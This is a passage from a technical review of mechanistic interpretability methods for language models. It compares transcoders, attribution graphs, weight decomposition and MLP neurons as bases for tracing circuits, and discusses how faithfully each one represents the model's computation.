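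Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the layers' outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoders recovered the two steps. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder used no features in the second layer. Its eight live features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs that make the expression true and wrote the final answer directly. A graph built from this transcoder would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, but deleting the second-layer neuron from the real network destroys the answer.

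The usual sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Some first-layer features have to be active anyway to reproduce the first layer's output, and giving them another decoder direction adds very little to the penalty. The tanh penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all the feature's decoder directions. Suppose a feature writes to one layer and has a penalty of $\tanh(2)$, or 0.96. Adding a second direction of the same length multiplies the joined vector's length by $\sqrt{2}$ and raises the penalty to 0.99, while a separate feature in the second layer would add another 0.96. With TopK, the extra direction adds no penalty.

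The shortcut is less practical when the computation is more complicated. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, a similar table would need 1,024 features just for the inputs that make the expression true. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such tables may be impractical in real language models, so they checked two of these models for signs of them.

In GPT-2 Small, cross-layer transcoders with 10,000 features per layer often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers. Per-layer transcoders that were also trained jointly had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the features' positive contribution to the predicted token came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder. With per-layer transcoders, the cumulative contribution grew steadily through the layers. However, different groups trained the two Gemma dictionaries,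 so the cross-layer design may not explain the whole difference.

The two Gemma dictionaries also led to different explanations of how the model predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features in the model changed its prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and suggested that the model had memorised the text.

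The intervention is good evidence that the verb features matter, and it makes pure memorisation less plausible. But nobody knows the correct circuit for this prompt, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the per-layer transcoders could have introduced steps that the model doesn't take. In two public cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features that relied more on their later decoder directions were less similar to any of the model's neurons. This evidence is indirect, and they call their result preliminary.

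### Why features span layers at all

Cross-layer features make graphs much easier to read. For the capital-city analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues report that paths from input to output average 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The per-layer graph contains a seven-step path in which every feature represents Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph replaces all of these features with features in layer 1.

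Such chains may come from how information persists in the residual stream. In many models, the stream's norm grows with depth and each layer rescales its input, so older information becomes relatively weaker unless later layers amplify it. Seven Copenhagen features in a row may be the model repeatedly amplifying one signal, in which case a single feature is a fair summary. Using a single feature also avoids the risk that one missing feature in a long chain stops researchers from tracing the path further back.

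But in the same example, the cross-layer graph's summary leaves out an interaction that appears in the per-layer graph. There, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and features for the city and the country then strengthen each other. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model also works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful here.

To distinguish amplification from a new step, Lange and colleagues suggest checking whether the later layer writes in a different direction from the one it reads. In the XOR network it does, because the neurons' outputs and the final answer occupy separate directions. They also propose changing the transcoder, either by penalising the length of each decoder direction separately, so that writing to two layers is penalised twice as much as writing to one, or by letting each feature write only to the next few layers. They haven't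 tested these changes systematically, and a reader who tried a version of the separate penalty on Qwen 3 saw little change in the distribution of active features across layers.

### Whether only wrong predictions matter

A reader of an early version of the XOR study objected that the cross-layer transcoder had reproduced the network perfectly on all 16 inputs. The reader argued that faithfulness matters only if an unfaithful circuit makes wrong predictions on new inputs, and that the study should have tested such inputs, for example numbers other than 1 and −1.

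The suggestion is reasonable, but the result would depend on which numbers we tried. Consider a lookup table of four features such as $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, one for each true case. As long as all the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the table and the two-step network both give

$$\text{ReLU}(|a - b| + |c - d| - 3),$$

so they always agree. They can differ outside that range. If $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 0$, the network outputs 1 and the table outputs 0.

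One of the study's authors replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than correct predictions. Two programs might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. A description of how one works would be wrong for the other, even though their outputs always match. The reader didn't dispute the definition, but still cared about unfaithfulness only when it leads to wrong predictions.

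The disagreement shrinks if predictions include the effects of interventions. Let $a = c = 1$ and $b = d = -1$, so that the network and the table both output 1. If we erase the first neuron's output before it reaches the second layer, the network's answer falls to 0. The table's answer remains 1, because its features produce the answer directly. Researchers often want to know what would happen if they changed something inside a model, and here the table would give them a wrong prediction even though it is correct on every ordinary input.

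### Testing graphs on the original model

Matching outputs is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLPs that they studied in FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders and generated images for 512 prompts. The images were qualitatively the same as the original model's, and the researchers concluded that the transcoders were faithful enough for circuit analysis. The result shows that the transcoders' errors don't ruin the output, but transcoders could also produce such images by accurately predicting the MLPs' outputs through shortcuts that the model doesn't use.

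An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, an error-corrected copy of the original model built from transcoder features. Interventions are more informative because researchers can make the change the graph suggests in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this makes the test partly independent of the copy. If the copy misrepresents the computation, it will tend to predict effects that don't appear.

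Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed to that of 9 plus 9, while the tens digit stayed the same, as the separate paths would suggest. The match wasn't perfect, because suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 plus 6 would give a last digit of 2.

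In a broader test on 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in each graph, one at a time, and measured how much each later feature changed in the original model. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This is fairly strong, but the comparison ignored whether each effect was positive or negative.

Some of that agreement may also be automatic. If researchers hold attention fixed and remove one feature's contribution, the input to the next feature has to change by about the weight of the edge between them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore describe the confirmation of direct edges as "nearly forced". Effects further downstream are the better test. If feature A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A will lower B almost by construction, but C will fall only if the original model also passes on the change in B.

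The most demanding test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compare how their activations respond. One layer after the change, the two responses have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies a normalised squared error of at least 0.36, so most of the error comes from a difference in direction rather than size.

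As the differences build up over later layers, the direction of the response gradually becomes less accurate and its size can become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size goes wrong because the copy freezes the numbers that rescale the stream, while the original model recalculates them after the change. Per-layer transcoders gave similar directions and a smaller error after one layer, but the errors of the largest ones built up slightly faster. Cross-layer features may have an advantage because their paths are shorter.

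These results seem worse than the success of individual case studies would suggest. One reason is that the case studies test less precise predictions. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features, try several ranges of layers, and report the range with the largest effect. They also often need unnaturally large changes. In the "DAG" example, reversing the sign of the feature for an A in second place had only a minor effect on the output, but multiplying its strength by −5 had a clear effect. The graphs therefore predict the general direction of an effect a few layers away more reliably than its exact size at the end of the model.

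### Starting from the weights

Apollo Research suggested avoiding some of these problems by decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations. The weights define what the model computes on every input, whereas activations also reflect the data. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

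The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of many rank-one matrices, chosen so that only a few matter on any given input. These matrices must add up to the original weights, and removing any combination of the unimportant ones, partly or completely, must not change the output much. There are too many combinations to check, so during training an adversary searches for the ones that change the output most.

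These requirements rule out some of the shortcuts available to a transcoder. In the absolute-value example, suppose we added a piece that handles $p$ to the pieces that already handle the three coordinates. Using all of them on $p$ would give twice the correct output, so they couldn't add up to the original weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues report a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than per-layer and cross-layer transcoders achieved under standard training. The pieces their method found were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' features and split less, and the team used them to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. The method addresses the objection about activations more directly than a transcoder does. But the model they tested has 67 million parameters, which is very small for a language model, and we don't yet know whether the method works as well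 on large ones.

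## MLP neurons as an alternative basis

MLP neurons are the most obvious basis to look for in a model's weights, and using them doesn't require training a dictionary. A trained dictionary's directions and activations are both estimates, and the data may not determine either. A neuron's output direction is a column of the model's weight matrix, and the model computes the neuron's activation directly. The MLP's output is exactly the sum of these directions times their activations, so this decomposition has no reconstruction error, and the model's weights and input fully determine it.

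Neurons are also easy to connect, for the same reason as transcoder features. Neuron $i$ adds $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $a_i$ is its activation and $w_i$ its output direction. If we freeze attention and rescaling, its direct contribution to a later neuron with input direction $r_j$ is $a_i\,(w_i \cdot r_j)$, an activation times a fixed weight.

Researchers stopped using neurons as a feature basis because too many are active at once and many respond to unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues made neurons sparse by keeping only those with activations above a threshold, but the remaining neurons still did worse than transcoders on every measure they used. Several groups challenged that conclusion in 2026.

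### Circuits made of neurons

A neuron can be strongly active without affecting the answer, so a threshold on activation may keep neurons that don't affect it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead selects neurons by their estimated effect on the output. The paper also points out that earlier work on circuits used a poor baseline. That work compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP's output, which have no special meaning, rather than with the neurons.

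RelP runs one backward pass through a copy of the model in which attention scores, normalization factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity stay fixed at their values for the prompt. This copy resembles the local replacement model, but it keeps the original neurons, so it needs no error nodes.

Most current models have gated MLPs, whose neurons need one more rule. A gated neuron computes two numbers from its input, $g = r_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $u = r_{\text{up}} \cdot x$, and its activation is

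$$a = \varphi(g)\,u,$$

where $\varphi(g)$ is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and close to zero when $g$ is very negative. Suppose $g = 3$, $u = 2$ and $\varphi(g) \approx g$, so that the activation is about 6. Multiplying each number by its gradient credits $g$ with 6 and $u$ with 6, twice the total. RelP halves the gradient at every such product, and the credits again add up to the activation.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 to test it. In one test, they replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation, which should preserve the preference for the right verb. In the other, they replaced the neurons inside the circuit instead, which should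 remove that preference.

About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, in a model with some 459,000 neurons at each token position. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller than these neuron circuits. With integrated gradients, an older method that averages gradients over several steps, neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates but somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP removed this difference. The results were similar when the researchers looked for circuits without the contrasting sentences.

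The circuit's connections are less compact than its neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to keep over 80% of the preference. A graph of that size is too large for a person to read, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily.

They also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 important neurons for this question, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched groups that Anthropic had found in another model with a cross-layer transcoder. Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed "Texas", the model named the capitals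 of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

The interventions are good evidence that these neurons matter, although choosing 23 of 257 by hand could bias the result toward the expected explanation. The agreement benchmark compared neurons with SAEs, not transcoders, so it doesn't directly overturn the earlier result.

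### Two features in each gated neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski made the direct comparison. They start from the fact that a gated neuron can have a strong activation of either sign. When the activation is strong, $g$ is nearly always positive, while $u$ is positive about as often as it is negative. With $g = 3$, the neuron adds about $6w$ to the stream if $u = 2$ and about $-6w$ if $u = -2$, and these may mean quite different things.

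The two cases also respond to different inputs. Since $a \approx gu$ when $g$ is large, a small change in the input changes the activation along the direction

$$u\,r_{\text{gate}} + g\,r_{\text{up}}.$$

If $g$ and $u$ are about equal, this points along $r_{\text{up}} + r_{\text{gate}}$. If $u$ is about $-g$, it points along $r_{\text{up}} - r_{\text{gate}}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two features, each with one encoder direction and one decoder direction. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, which gives 20,480 sign-split neurons. Keeping only the strongest 50 or so at each token turns the MLP into a small TopK transcoder with no additional training.

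### Transcoder features that copy neurons

When Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs from transcoder features and from sign-split neurons, many nodes seemed to be the same in both. They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of one neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.7. In most transcoders, these features form a distinct cluster rather than the upper end of a continuous range.

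The study covered 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, including two cross-layer ones. In the second half of the layers, neuron features made up 51 to 59% of active features in seven of the transcoders and 14 to 48% in the other six. They made up a much smaller share of the dictionaries, about 4 to 31%, but they fired more than ten times as often as other features on average. In attribution graphs, they accounted for about 40% of the nodes or more in the last third of the layers with all nine transcoders tested, and at most 33% in the first third.

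Neuron features usually fire on only some of the inputs that activate their neurons. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron.

Some features that researchers had studied using dictionary learning have close counterparts among neurons. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest features for the number of characters in a line follow the activity of a single neuron, though one of the seven has quite different weights. A looser search across all layers found 142 candidate character-count features, of which only 27 were neuron features.

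### What the other features contribute

A transcoder feature that doesn't match any one neuron might still describe something real, such as a combination of several neurons. If so, it should help reproduce how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with the Jacobian, which earlier work had proposed matching during training. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of one matrix per active feature, so they could separate the contributions of neuron features from those of other features.

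In Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone matched the MLP's Jacobian about as well as the full transcoder did, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The other features alone scored only about 0.05. Results were similar in late layers for all six Gemma transcoders tested, except in the last few layers, where the other features contributed more.

In those late layers, an equal number of the strongest neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders. Each neuron's contribution also has rank one, so the rank limit can't fully explain the transcoders' low scores. But the neurons have a built-in advantage, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of neuron contributions. The low score for the other features is more informative, since a useful combination of neurons could have scored well on the test.

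The second test was stability. Independently trained SAEs disagree on many features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same for transcoders. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with different random seeds. They counted a feature as stable if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of a single feature in the other run.

| Dictionary size | Stable features | Neuron features | Both |
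|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of stable features, to 22,000. This total is close to the number of sign-split neurons, 20,480, but the similarity is partly a coincidence, because only 10,500 of the stable features are neuron features.

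A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had about 67,000 stable features, but only 13,000 of them were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they can't explain the other stable features, which match no neuron. Most stable features are therefore neuron features in many of their TopK transcoders, but not in transcoders in general.

Part of the instability comes from the training method. In a TopK transcoder, features that matched no neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions, while those that matched one had moved almost completely away from theirs. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most live features of both kinds had moved substantially. Starting the encoder directions at neurons rather than at random raised the share of features with a neuron-like encoder from 11% to 92%. Whether a feature matches a neuron can therefore depend on its starting direction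 as well as on what the MLP does.

Training an MLP to match a layer's outputs can fail to recover the layer's neurons even when the error is small. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new MLP, without any sparsity constraint, to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. It had the same structure and number of neurons, so it could in principle copy the original exactly. Its error was only 2.3%, but it reproduced 73% of the neurons. An MLP with half as many neurons reproduced 28%.

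Earlier work traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same small subspace, 63 of which closely match these neurons. Removing the 63 reduced accuracy from 94% to 75%. Removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so the researchers regard them as probable artefacts of training. But removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 31%. The 24 therefore seem to matter once the 63 are gone, which is hard to reconcile with their being artefacts.

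### Where transcoders still do better

Transcoders reproduce the MLP's output much more accurately than the MLP's strongest neurons do. Keeping only the strongest neurons of Gemma 3 4B gives a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) above 1, which is worse than predicting the average output, and changes the model's predictions a lot. This agrees with an earlier finding by Ameisen and colleagues.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear correction, a matrix that multiplies the pruned MLP's output. With this correction, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although they still had higher reconstruction error. The same pattern appeared in other models. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter for the model's behaviour.

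The comparison is not entirely fair to transcoders, because the correction was trained directly to match the original model's predictions and the transcoders had no equivalent training. The correction has about 6.6 million parameters per layer in Gemma 3 4B. Similar fine-tuning had brought the predictions of GPT-2 transcoders closer to the original model's. The result therefore shows that the strongest neurons carry most of the information needed for the predictions, but not that they would beat a transcoder with equivalent training.

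Transcoders also have features for specific things that no single neuron represents. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski found the neuron and the transcoder feature in the first six layers that best detected the pair. They then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated each one. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. Classifiers that combined eight neurons still ranked a real example above a near miss at least 98% of the time, so the information was present but spread across neurons.

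The transcoder's training method makes a large difference. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder but only 2.6% for an ordinary TopK one. Neurons did better on broader concepts. Across the 113 classification tasks Kantamneni and colleagues collected, the best single neuron in Gemma 3 4B beat the best transcoder feature on 70 and lost on 18. Neurons also had a higher average than the features of every other transcoder tested.

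A neuron's weaker activations are harder to interpret than its strongest ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed Claude Haiku 4.5 ten passages for each of two features, then asked which feature another passage belonged to. The model was about as accurate with neurons as with transcoder features when all the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably less accurate with neurons when the passages covered the full range of activation.

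When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder, however, has features that fire only on "red". Their decoder directions are close to weighted sums of a few neurons. One such direction has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the best single neuron and 0.85 with a combination of four. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve real polysemanticity, but they are unsure to what extent the model itself represents such features.

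### Reading neurons by what they do

Polysemantic neurons might be easier to understand if their meanings were related. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Part of that evidence was a famous Inception v1 circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata, who helped find the circuit in 2019, now says nothing in the network reads the combination.

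The essay attributes the model's unreadable late layers mostly to flaws in its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret at first, but 99 to 100% were after the architecture was improved, with the model's size and training data unchanged. Smaller versions of the network had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things.

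To explain the remaining mixtures, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to detect nearby meanings. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this explanation is right, the combination isn't arbitrary, but a description of the final neuron must still cover both "iy" and "do it yourself".

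In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of sign-split neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and advises against treating the percentages as precise.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these experts increased the model's loss by only 2.9%.

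The remaining 7.8% may still be a lot of neurons. In the related Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, nine experts with 512 neurons each run on every token, so 7.8% would be about 360 neurons per layer, while typical transcoders use fewer than 100 active features. But each layer of that model has 131,584 neurons, or 263,168 after splitting by sign, which is as many units as a large dictionary has. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on such models.

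Tigges and colleagues studied what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons activate it and which later neurons use its output, then grouping these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were polysemantic. The analysis included baselines with random directions, which matters because partly random dictionaries can also score well on interpretability tests.

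AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used them to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations from its description. Using these in place of the real ones undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that could be undone.
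- A model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass, even with a description that is too broad, because random text seldom resembles the text that activates a given neuron. The second test is more demanding because it measures the effect on the model, though only for strong activations.

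In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

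This makes a neuron's effect easier to describe, but the neuron is still ambiguous as a detector, because its activation alone doesn't show whether the model has recognised text about the Bible or about computer security.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

### Objections to the new results

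Critics of Cammarata's essay doubt that readable neurons would make a whole model understandable. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, quotes two of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

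Hilton's estimate can be right even if most neurons have good descriptions, because knowing what each neuron does separately doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Even the simple choice between "has" and "have" involved about 200 neurons and a very large number of connections.

Another objection is that testing the descriptions on familiar text may not be enough. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, and suggests testing neurons on nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes, as a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should help predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The same objection applies to transcoders, whose errors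 already make some unusual prompts hard to trace.

### What neurons leave undescribed

MLP neurons are a basis only for what the MLPs compute. The residual stream also contains the token's embedding and whatever attention has copied from earlier tokens. For example, if an attention head copies a name from the previous sentence directly to the output, no neuron has to represent that name. An SAE on the residual stream can describe information from any component.

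Neuron output directions can still be useful in the residual stream. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap steered models by adding these directions to activations, which worked about as well as trained methods. Individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

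Using neurons doesn't solve the problem of curved features either. In Gemma 3 4B, different neurons respond most strongly at different points along a line of text, much as SAE features do. A list of active neurons wouldn't show that together they represent one continuous quantity.

Neuron graphs also can't show why the model attended where it did, because RelP freezes the attention scores. Transcoder graphs have the same major gap.
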